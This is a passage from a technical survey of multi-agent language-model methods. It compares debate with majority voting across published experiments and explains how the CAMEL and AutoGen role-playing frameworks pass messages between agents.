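The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim that this kind of debate can make a model such as GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4. GPT-3.5 with debate did outperform GPT-4 at translating ambiguous Chinese sentences, but on the arithmetic questions GPT-4 without debate scored higher, at 51.0%.

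The benefit doesn't seem to extend to ordinary questions. In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) ran the same design with ChatGPT on five standard benchmarks, and it scored 1.6 to 9.3 points below a majority vote on every one. Requiring a debater to object probably helps when the first answer is usually wrong, as with trick questions, and hurts when it is usually right. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described below tests this design, so its value with newer models is unclear.

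Liang and colleagues also warn that a judge may favour its own model, but their results don't establish this. They had GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with 200 debates for each assignment of sides. The judge chose GPT-4's answer 136 times when GPT-4 argued the negative side and 120 times when it argued the affirmative. GPT-4 was the better model, so a fair judge would also have chosen it more often. To show bias, they would have needed to count how often the judge rejected a better answer from GPT-3.5.

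### Different models and weighted votes

Mixing different models addresses the problem of shared mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' ReConcile, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each give an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program groups the agents by answer and shows everyone the explanations and confidences, for up to three rounds. It also includes a few human-written explanations that corrected another agent's mistakes on earlier questions, as examples of what persuades that agent.

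The final answer comes from a weighted vote. If agent *i* gives answer *a*ᵢ with confidence *p*ᵢ, the program returns the answer *a* that maximises

Σᵢ *f*(*p*ᵢ) · 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*).

The function *f* spreads out the confidences, because models tend to give high ones whether they are right or wrong. A confidence of 1 gets a weight of 1, values from 0.9 up to 1 get 0.8, values from 0.8 up to 0.9 get 0.5, values between 0.6 and 0.8 get 0.3, and anything lower gets 0.1. Suppose two agents answer "no" with a confidence of 0.75 and one answers "yes" with 0.95. "Yes" wins by 0.8 to 0.6, although it would lose both a majority vote and a vote weighted by the original confidences.

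Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested the system on 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 79.0% |
| Without confidences | 77.7% |
| Without grouping by answer | 76.7% |
| Without the human explanations | 74.5% |
| ChatGPT as all three agents | 72.2% |

The mixture of models matters most. The confidences add only 1.3 points, which is too little to be sure of with 100 questions. The discussion also seems to have helped, since a weighted vote on the first answers was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 79.0% after two rounds. But on grade-school mathematics, the full system (85.3%) did no better than a vote over nine answers from ChatGPT alone (85.7%).

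Newer results on confidence are no more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, with each debate held between four copies of the same model. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Showing these scores to the other agents changed average accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points, depending on the model. Discarding the less confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 3.7 points with one model and lowered it by 7.5 with another. A developer with access to several good models would do better to mix them than to tune how confidences are weighted.

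### Fewer links between agents

In the original procedure every agent reads every other, so the amount of text grows quickly with the size of the team. Li and colleagues tested debates in which each agent reads only some of the others. They measure how connected a team is by its density,

*D* = 2*L* / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of agents and *L* the number of two-way links. Six agents can have up to 15 links, which gives a density of 1. If they form a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, there are six links and the density is 2/5.

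Li and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on 100 algebra problems and 100 grade-school problems. They used the same first-round answers for every density, so that luck in the first round would not affect the comparison.

| Density | Algebra | Grade-school mathematics | Saving in input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64.0% | 84.5% | |
| 4/5 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 13–15% |
| 3/5 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29% |
| 2/5 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 42–44% |

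Accuracy goes up and down without a trend, so the results don't show that sparse debates are more accurate. But sparse debates bring a large saving with no visible loss of accuracy. The saving comes from each agent reading two solutions instead of five.

Later systems try to choose the links well. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, wanted to stop overconfident agents from dominating. Their program calculates a weight for every pair of agents and lets an agent read only those whose weight is at least average. The weight for reading agent *i* is

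*W* = *C* × *R* × *I* / *S*,

where *C* estimates the ability of agent *i* from the size of its model and training data, *R* is its average confidence so far, *I* measures how much its answers have differed from the reader's, and *S* is larger the less it has taken part. Sun and colleagues report gains of up to 10 points on competition mathematics and a reduction of up to 71% in the text each agent reads. Those are the largest differences from any competing method, so typical gains are smaller. The formula is also incomplete as published, because *S* is zero in the first round and the program would have to divide by it. A similar system, in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), selects links from the agents' confidence, disagreement and past reliability.

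Wang and colleagues tested whether choosing links carefully is worthwhile. In their debates, each of eight copies of GPT-4o mini read two peers' responses per round. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks and tokens per question.

| How the program chose the two peers | Rounds | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ring | 14 | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| At random, new in each round | 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |
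| By a rule based on disagreement | 14 | 76.5% | 57,300 |
| Learned from practice questions | 14 | 76.3% | 57,600 |
| At random, new in each round | 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to support a conclusion. Most of the published averages and spreads appear to come from three runs of 50 questions per benchmark, although the paper describes five. The difference in cost is unmistakable and comes from ending the debate early. Tests with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave similar results, with one clear exception. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1 scored 96.0% after 14 rounds and 91.3% after three.

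Random links are thus a sensible default, and a more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better. But all the agents in this test were copies of one model. Choosing links carefully may matter more in a mixed team, where some agents are better than others. Li and colleagues found weak evidence of this with a team of one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral agents. The team scored 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the centre of the network and 65.8% with it at the edge.

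### Passing on only some of the messages

A program can also select messages by their content rather than fixing which agents read which. Nguyen and colleagues do this with an extra model call after each round. The model receives all the answers and the current majority answer, and identifies by number the agents whose answers disagree most with the majority and with one another. The program then forwards those answers unchanged. In the example with 117 and 124, this kept the correct minority answer among the forwarded messages, and the agents converged on it.

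They justify the method with a formula for how much information *N* similar answers contain. If each answer is a noisy estimate of the truth and any two have correlation *ρ*, the average of all *N* is as reliable as the average of

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, four agents are worth 1.6 independent ones and eight agents only 1.8. The formula assumes that errors average out to zero, so it explains why repetition adds little but doesn't cover a mistake that all the agents share.

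| Model | Ordinary debate | Majority vote | Debate with selected messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The gains over ordinary debate are consistent, but the selection may not account for all of them, because the full method also shows agents the majority answer and each peer's confidence. With the smallest model, the full method raised the arithmetic score from 63.7% to 74.7% even though the selection removed few messages, forwarding an average of 3.7 out of 4. Showing only the majority answer gave 68.0%, and showing only the confidences gave 69.7%. The comparison with voting is also slightly unfair, because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate, while a vote on the first answers has only one round.

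## Checking a debate against a plain vote

Each agent in a debate first answers alone, so a developer can take a majority vote of those first answers and compare it with the debate's outcome to see what the exchange added. Du and colleagues made this comparison only on their two mathematics tasks, while *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made it on seven tests.

### Five answers before and after a debate

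Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three formats: every agent reads all the others' answers, each agent reads only some of them, or a central agent combines the answers. The debates ran for two, three or five rounds after the first answers. The vote counts only the five first answers.

The table gives the scores in percent. For each model, the debate columns show the format with the highest average. Both formats had two rounds, with every agent reading all the others for Qwen and fewer links between agents for Llama.

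| Test | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one agent | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
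| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting had the higher average with both models. It also used much less compute, since the debate starts with the same five answers and then generates at least ten more.

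With Qwen, though, debate and voting were closer than their overall averages suggest. Debate beat the vote on four of the seven tests and tied on a fifth. Excluding arithmetic, the averages are almost identical (73.4% for debate and 73.2% for voting). Voting's lead is more solid with Llama, where it won six tests and stays about two points ahead without arithmetic.

Professional medicine is the exception that Choi and colleagues discuss most. The best Qwen debate scored 81.6% there, against 79.4% for the vote. When the agents had role prompts such as "doctor" and "psychologist", debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. Choi and colleagues suggest that roles chosen for the task may help. But the test has 272 questions, so these gaps are only six and five questions, and with Llama the vote scored higher than debate. The last test in the table offers two options, and both models scored close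 to 50%, so its results are weak evidence for either method.

Longer debates did not help. When every Qwen agent read every other agent's responses, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. The methods differed less with stronger models. In the tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, the best debate and the vote were never more than one percentage point apart.

### The martingale argument

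Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. When the agent reads an answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

Suppose this agent reads the answers of three peers, each of whom is right with probability 0.6. The number of right answers among the three can be anything from zero to three:

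| Right answers read | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.064 | (3, 5) | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | (4, 4) | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | (5, 3) | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | (6, 2) | 0.750 |

On average the agent reads 1.8 right answers, so its expected belief is (3 + 1.8)/8 = 0.6, the same as before the debate. A debate may move the agent's belief a long way up or down, but the changes average out to zero.

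The same calculation works for any counts. If the counts add up to *S*, the agent's belief is *p*, and it reads *n* answers from peers whose average belief is also *p*, then its expected new belief is

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Under the theorem, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale as long as it matches the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another. It can fail in a ring, where neighbours' beliefs differ after the first round, although Choi and colleagues found only small departures there.

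A vote does improve on a single agent in this model. If each agent is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three agents and 68.3% with five. Choi and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the vote's probability of success, but it is very loose for small teams. For these five agents, the bound is only 9.5%.

After one round of debate, the three agents share one of the four beliefs in the table. If they then vote again, they are right 64.2% of the time, averaged over the four cases, which is slightly less often than in the first vote. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they now tend to be wrong at the same time because all three have read the same answers.

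### Do agents respond to the arguments?

In this model an agent reads "595" and adds one to a count, whereas a real agent also reads the calculation that led to 595. If a sound calculation persuades a mistaken agent more often than a faulty one misleads a correct agent, the theorem doesn't apply and accuracy should rise with debate.

In some of Du and colleagues' debates, the agents all began wrong and ended right. In the download problem, for example, two wrong answers led to a correct third. These cases don't refute the counting model, because they can occur in it too. An agent with counts (3, 2) that reads three wrong answers still has a belief of 0.375 in the right one, and may well give it next time. A handful of published transcripts isn't enough to distinguish this from real persuasion. The test is whether corrections outnumber the cases in which a right answer turns wrong.

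In the largest experiment so far, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran debates with 23 open models and compared the agents' answers before and after. Agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Individual agents therefore became more accurate on average, so their belief in the correct answer was not a martingale. Debate still did no better than voting in the same experiment, because a vote over independent answers corrected about as many individual errors.

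Choi and colleagues present their data as support for the theorem. The average accuracy of individual Qwen agents stayed almost flat over five rounds on sentence completion (79.0% to 78.7%), but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series also seems to begin after the first exchange, since its first value for arithmetic is 54.0%, while one agent alone scored 81.4%. If so, the flat curves leave out the largest change, which was a drop in accuracy.

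Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether the content of the messages affects accuracy. In one set of debates between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the program replaced every peer's message with one about a different question. Accuracy on a hard multiple-choice exam was 55.0% with these irrelevant messages and 56.7% with the real ones, so this small model evidently made little use of its peers' arguments.

The same paper gives a useful condition for when an exchange helps. Let *u* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and *v* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Average accuracy rises only if it starts below

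*p** = *u* / (*u* + *v*).

With *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.05, the threshold is 80%. Debate would help these agents on questions they get right 60% of the time and hurt them on questions they get right 90% of the time, although they are four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. The formula assumes that *u* and *v* don't depend on how many peers are right, which is doubtful given the conformity described in the previous section.

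Theories that start from other assumptions reach different conclusions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a rival model from 2025, in which agents infer a shared underlying concept and debate can beat the first vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with correctness. The proof is sound under those assumptions, but Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest that small models' confidence isn't reliable enough to bring much benefit.

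### How much room there is

Choi and colleagues estimated what debate could achieve if agents kept their corrected answers. In their oracle variant, the program has access to the right answer and freezes any agent that gives it, so that other agents can't persuade that agent to change its answer. After five rounds, Qwen's score on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. The average over the seven tests reached 83.6% in the best format, nearly seven points above the vote.

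No one can build the oracle system without the answer key, and the figure exaggerates what persuasion could do, because an agent that guesses at random and stops when it happens to be right will also do well. On the two-option test, where the agents were close to guessing, the oracle raised the score from 48.3% to 66.0%. On arithmetic, the oracle reached at most 94%, against 99% for the vote, although the paper states that it always beats voting by a large margin.

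Two variants of debate need no answer key because they treat the majority answer as correct. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority of the previous round. In the other, the agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. Both raised Qwen's two-round average from about 73% to about 76%, still slightly below the vote. They seem to work mainly by making the debate more like a vote.

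*When Debate Helps* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which debate improved results more when the first answers included more correct proposals to adopt. Debate may therefore work mostly by choosing among existing answers, with new solutions like the one to the download problem accounting for a smaller part of the benefit.

### What a debate costs in independent answers

The vote in Choi and colleagues' study counted only five answers. A debate costs far more than a vote of that size, so the same money would pay for a larger vote.

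Take three agents, two revision rounds, a question of 200 tokens and answers of 300 tokens. In the first round each agent reads the question and writes an answer, which takes 3 × (200 + 300) = 1,500 tokens. In a revision round each agent reads the question and all three previous answers, including its own, and writes a new one. That takes 3 × (200 + 900 + 300) = 4,200 tokens. The whole debate uses

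1,500 + 2 × 4,200 = 9,900 tokens.

An independent answer uses 500 tokens, so the debate's 9,900 tokens are enough for 19 of them. If agents read only their peers' answers and not their own, the total is 8,100 tokens, enough for 16 answers. Five agents under the first set of assumptions would use 22,500 tokens, enough for 45 answers.

Providers usually charge more for output than for input, which favours debate, since 7,200 of its 9,900 tokens are input and only 2,700 are output. If output costs five times as much, the debate costs the same as 12 independent answers. If only output is charged for, it costs the same as nine. The vote is faster, because all its answers can be generated at once, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one.

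If each agent is right 60% of the time on a question with two options, a majority vote of nine is right 73.3% of the time and a vote of 19 is right 81.4% of the time. A three-agent debate has to beat one of these figures, depending on how computation is counted, rather than the 64.8% of a three-way vote. On a real test, the accuracy to beat is usually lower, because more samples don't help on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

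### Tests at equal cost

Ferreira and colleagues compared debates among three agents over three rounds with votes over nine independent answers, so that both methods generated the same number of answers. They tested 23 models with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters, and each score in the table is an average over all the models.

| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
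| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting each clearly beat a single agent in three of the four tests. The two methods differed significantly only on common sense, where voting did better. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the votes, so a vote using the same number of tokens would have had about 30 answers. Nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange. In a separate test of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% for the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat.

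Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured tokens directly, with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debating 250 exam questions over three rounds. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. Given the uncertainty, debate could still be up to 3.5 points more accurate. The methods differed more clearly in how often they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer, which happened on 16.4% of the questions after debate and on 2.4% with five independent answers.

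Agents may improve their answers more by revising alone than by debating. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that corrected their own answers in isolation did better than debating copies of the same model. But the debaters saw only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so they had little argument to respond to. According to *Think More or Read More?* (2026), several other studies with matched budgets have found that self-correction or one long chain of reasoning can equal or beat debate.

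*MADIAVE* (2025), however, found that debate beat a vote when GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that descriptions leave unstated. Two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, a vote over ten answers 86.7%, and a single answer 85.7%. Both methods made ten calls, but the debate processed more text because the agents also read each other's answers. The advantage was largest for home products, at 2.6 points. Debate may suit this kind of task better than arithmetic because one agent can point out a detail that another overlooked.

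None of these tests used a leading model of 2026. A stronger model might judge other agents' arguments better, but it would also start from a higher accuracy, where the threshold *p** makes a gain harder.

### Four replies

Researchers have proposed four main ways to improve debate's results against a plain vote: mixing model families, training models to debate, debating only uncertain questions, and overturning the majority when it looks unreliable. None has shown a clear overall advantage over a vote that uses the same number of tokens. One method of overturning the majority does beat a plain vote over the same answers, but it involves no debate.

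**Mixing model families.** *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) urges researchers to use a mix of models. In its experiments, each agent ran on either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. The standard debate scored 6.4% higher with this mixture than the average of its scores with each model alone. That average is a weak baseline, because a developer with access to both models would use the better one. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared mixed teams with the best single-model team and found no substantial gain.

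The best test of a debate between different models is to compare it with a vote over answers from the same models. Ferreira and colleagues did this for 80 teams of three different models, using nine independent answers for each vote. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.61. Debate corrected more wrong first-round majorities in mixed teams than in teams of copies (63.7% against 42.9%), but mixing models helped voting just as much. Teams of five agents from four models matched the vote, and on MMLU some of them beat it by 2.8 points with an equal number of answers. ReConcile's gain from discussion, described in the previous section, was not compared with a vote using equal compute. The advice there to mix good models still holds, but a developer should try a vote among them before a debate.

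Giving copies of one model different personalities is a poor substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and selected the most varied teams. These teams scored 2 to 4 points lower than ordinary debate on common-sense questions. Teams with three nearly identical personas scored even lower, so the variety didn't cause the drop. Small models apparently do worse when playing any such persona.

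**Training models to debate.** In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption behind the martingale by adding a term to the counting model for the agent's own critique of what it has read. Suppose the agent with counts (3, 2) reads three answers as before and also adds two counts from its critique, of which 1.5 on average go to the right answer. Its expected belief rises from 0.60 to (3 + 1.8 + 1.5)/10 = 0.63. The effect shrinks with each round because the same two counts are added to a larger total.

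Training the model on its own disagreements is meant to improve the critique. The model first writes several solutions to a mathematics problem. The program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shows both to the model and prompts it for a final answer. In both stages, the model receives a reward of +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one.

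With ordinary training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered the average score on four mathematics tests from 54.2% to 53.6%. With the new training, debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. Liu and colleagues also report votes over answers drawn separately from the same trained model, with 32 answers per question on three of the four tests.

| Test | Vote over the first five answers | Debate | Separate vote |
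| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.4% (4 answers) |
| AMC 2023 | 80.0% | 88.0% | 93.6% (32 answers) |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.4% (32 answers) |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 32.2% | 34.4% (32 answers) |
| Average | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

Voting over 32 answers beat debate on all three tests, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. On MATH500, voting over only four answers did about as well as debate. A vote over 32 answers uses about as many tokens as the debate, counting input and output equally. Mathematical solutions are much longer than the questions, so a debate in which five agents each write a solution, then read all five and write a new one, uses about as many tokens as 5 + 5 × 6 = 35 answers. Voting requires the model to write far more text, 32 answers rather than ten, and would cost more if output tokens were priced much higher than input tokens. The training therefore improved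 the model in general, and voting made better use of the improvement than debate did.

A program can ask for a few independent answers and start a debate only if they disagree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested this on 300 questions that require several facts. The program took three answers and started a debate between two agents, with a moderator, only if all three differed. Every method tested could generate up to 960 tokens per question.

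| Model | Vote over three | Always debate | Debate if all three differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 43.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 49.0% | 47.0% | 50.7% |

The gains over the better fixed method, 1.3 and 1.7 points, are within the noise. Debates also used several times as many of the permitted tokens as votes did. When all three answers differ, there is no majority, so the "vote" amounts to picking one of them. On the 74 questions where this happened, Llama's debates raised accuracy from 16% to 35%. Drawing more answers might also have helped, but Hu and colleagues didn't try it.

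The paper's main finding concerns the questions this rule misses. According to the abstract, the vote had been unanimous and wrong in 66% of the cases where debate helped Llama. By the paper's own counts, the share is 17 of 47, or 36%, and it reaches 66% only if two-to-one votes are included. Either way, much of debate's benefit comes on questions where the first answers give little or no warning of an error. But on the unanimous questions, debate corrected 17 answers and spoiled 18.

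A more elaborate system, *HCP-MAD* (2026), uses debate in stages and ends with a weighted vote. It scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 52.53% when a plain vote of independent agents replaced the last stage. These percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, in which case the difference would be three questions.

**Overturning the majority.** In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates between GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. The final answers split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in a quarter of those. They trained a small classifier, which is not a language model, to recognise when the minority was right from signs in the debate record, such as how much support each side's reasoning received and who changed position.

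The classifier overturned 48 majority votes, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points from 74.3%. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, overturned 164, 94 of them wrongly. The 1.7-point gain depends on a separate cutoff for each test, chosen on the same data used to calculate the score. With a single cutoff for all tests, also chosen after the results were known, the gain was 1.1 points. The method needs questions with known answers for training. Its baseline is the vote after the debate, so the results don't show that the whole system beats independent answers with the same amount of computation. The baseline also looks weak. It scored 70.8% on grade-school mathematics, where a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 87.1% in Choi and colleagues' test, although the baseline's questions may have been harder.

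*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes a voting method that can overturn a majority without any debate. It draws 128 answers from one small model and divides them into 16 groups. A group whose answers agree keeps most of its vote, while a divided group passes much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. On 12,032 exam questions, this method scored 42.2%, against 40.7% for a majority vote of the 16 groups. Both methods use the same answers, and comparing the reasoning requires only an additional model that turns texts into vectors. Part of the gain may come from ties, which counted as errors for the majority vote. If the rest of the gain holds up with stronger models, this method will be a stronger baseline for testing debate than a majority vote.

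### Setting up the comparison

A developer who already has a debate running can take a vote among the first answers in its logs, which requires no new model calls. If that vote does as well as the debate's final answers, the developer can drop the later rounds. If the debate does better, the next step is to add up all the tokens it used, generate independent answers to the same questions with the same number of tokens, and take a vote among those.

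Errors in extracting the final answer from the text can decide whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format in curly brackets, Qwen scored 88.7% on grade-school mathematics with debate and 94.0% with voting. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' study, it scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from agents writing answers that were easier to extract after seeing one another's. Checking a sample of the answers marked wrong will reveal extraction errors.

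The other fault lowers debate's score. The text agents must read grows with each round. If it fills the context window, an agent has no room to reply and returns an empty answer, which counts as wrong. Five of Ferreira and colleagues' models had this problem. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, returned empty answers in 93% to 100% of its final rounds on several tests with seven agents. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before the researchers enlarged the windows and by 0.1 afterwards. They advise a window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens allowed per turn.

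## Setting up a role-playing conversation: CAMEL and AutoGen

In a role-playing conversation, unlike a debate, the agents do different jobs. In the simplest version, which CAMEL uses, one agent decides what to do next and the other does it. Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested sparse debates, built CAMEL to replace the person who normally steers a chatbot through a long task. Someone who knows nothing about trading, for example, would struggle to guide a model through writing a trading program, so CAMEL has a second agent do the guiding.

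### Instructions from one agent, solutions from the other

1. A person supplies an idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer.
2. A separate model call, the task specifier, makes the idea concrete. In the example it proposed a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades according to whether they are positive or negative.
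3. The program gives the two agents their role prompts. The stock trader is the "AI user", which gives instructions, and the programmer is the "AI assistant", which carries them out.
4. The AI user gives one instruction, such as installing the necessary Python libraries, and the assistant replies with a solution. They repeat this until the AI user declares the task done.

After round *t*, the history consists of all the instructions *I* and solutions *S* so far:

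*M*ₜ = {(*I*₀, *S*₀), …, (*I*ₜ, *S*ₜ)}

The AI user *U* and the assistant *A* then produce the next pair:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ), *S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

Both agents re-read the whole conversation every time, so the cost grows with the square of its length.

People write prompts only at the start of the conversation, which Li and colleagues call inception prompting. The prompts are templates with blanks for the roles and the task, so moving to a new subject mostly means filling in the blanks, although the researchers added some rules for conversations about programming. They combined 50 user roles, 50 assistant roles and 10 tasks per pair to produce 25,000 conversations, which they used as training data for other models.

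### How the conversations broke down

Li and colleagues ran both agents on GPT-3.5 and describe four ways in which the conversations went wrong.

| Breakdown | What happens | Rule in the role prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role flipping | The assistant starts giving instructions, and the AI user follows them | Each prompt names both roles and forbids switching |
| Repetition | The assistant restates the instruction and does nothing else | No separate rule, though the one below probably helps |
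| Empty promises | The assistant replies "I will..." and does not follow through | Every reply must start with "Solution:" and be specific |
| Endless loops | The agents keep thanking each other or saying goodbye | The AI user must send a fixed marker when the task is done |

The assistant must also end every solution with "Next request", which prompts the AI user to continue. Role flipping probably occurs because chat models are trained to answer requests, while the AI user has to make requests. In some of the endless loops, the agents' messages acknowledged that they were stuck, but the loops continued.

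The prompts did not make the behaviour fully reliable, so the program also checks for some of these faults and ends the conversation if, for example, the assistant gives an instruction.

### Weak evidence that CAMEL's conversations help

Li and colleagues compared CAMEL with a single answer from GPT-3.5 on 100 general tasks and 100 coding tasks. On the general tasks they collected 453 human judgments, of which 76.3% favoured CAMEL, 10.4% favoured the single answer and 13.3% were ties. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose CAMEL on 73% of the general tasks and 76% of the coding tasks.

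The comparison is seriously flawed because GPT-4 first summarized each CAMEL conversation into one solution, so the judges compared GPT-4's text with text from the weaker GPT-3.5. CAMEL could also use up to 40 messages, while GPT-3.5 alone had one. Having GPT-4 rewrite the GPT-3.5 answers too would have removed the first problem.

Wu and colleagues tried CAMEL on a school algebra problem while developing AutoGen. The problem was to simplify

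(√160 / √252) × (√245 / √108)

and they chose the roles "Math Solver" and "Python Programmer". The task specifier turned this into a different task, writing a program that accepts four integers and simplifies the resulting expression. The agents then built the program one small instruction at a time, first importing libraries and then defining an empty function. The resulting code didn't run, and neither agent gave an answer. Wu and colleagues mainly blame the lack of any way to execute code. The task specifier deserves some of the blame as well, because a step that helps with a vague idea can distort a problem that is already exact.

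### How AutoGen passes messages

AutoGen makes code execution part of the conversation. Its basic component is the conversable agent, an object that exchanges messages with others and keeps its own history. It can produce its replies with a language model, with tools, by asking a person, or with a mixture of these. The framework supplies two ready-made types:

- The **assistant agent** uses a language model to write answers and code.
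- The **user proxy agent** takes the user's place. It can ask a person for input, and if it gets none, it runs any code it finds in the assistant's message.

Every conversable agent has the same three functions. `send` delivers a message to another agent, `receive` accepts one, and `generate_reply` produces a reply. By default, receiving a message triggers `generate_reply`, and the agent sends the result back to the sender unless a stopping condition is met. After the first message, the two agents therefore continue the conversation without a central controller.

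Developers can replace the way an agent produces its reply. In a chess program by Wu and colleagues, a player agent first sends its move to a board agent, which checks whether the move is legal. If it isn't, the player has to propose another. The player sends a message to its opponent only after the board agent accepts a move, and the opponent never sees the exchange with the board. Developers can build larger systems the same way, by having one agent consult others before it replies, or they can use a group chat in which a manager picks each speaker.

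Developers control the conversation partly through ordinary code, such as the limit on automatic replies, and partly through the assistant's role prompt, which includes an instruction to correct its code after an error. Wu and colleagues warn that models don't follow such instructions perfectly, so other parts of the system have to handle the exceptions. They advise developers to have a person review every round at first, and to remove that review once the system works on small cases.

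The user proxy usually runs without a language model. An assistant and a user proxy then amount to a single agent with a code interpreter, although they count as two agents in AutoGen.

### One task, message by message

In the conversation that Wu and colleagues published, AutoGen solved the same algebra problem at the first attempt. The run below is a constructed example that adds a failure. AutoGPT, an early single-agent system, wrote the faulty program for this problem. The working program and its output come from AutoGen.

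1. The user proxy sends the problem to the assistant.
2. The assistant's `receive` function adds the problem to its history and triggers `generate_reply`, which calls the model. The model writes a Python program that calculates the four square roots, combines them and calls `math.simplify`. The assistant sends this program back.
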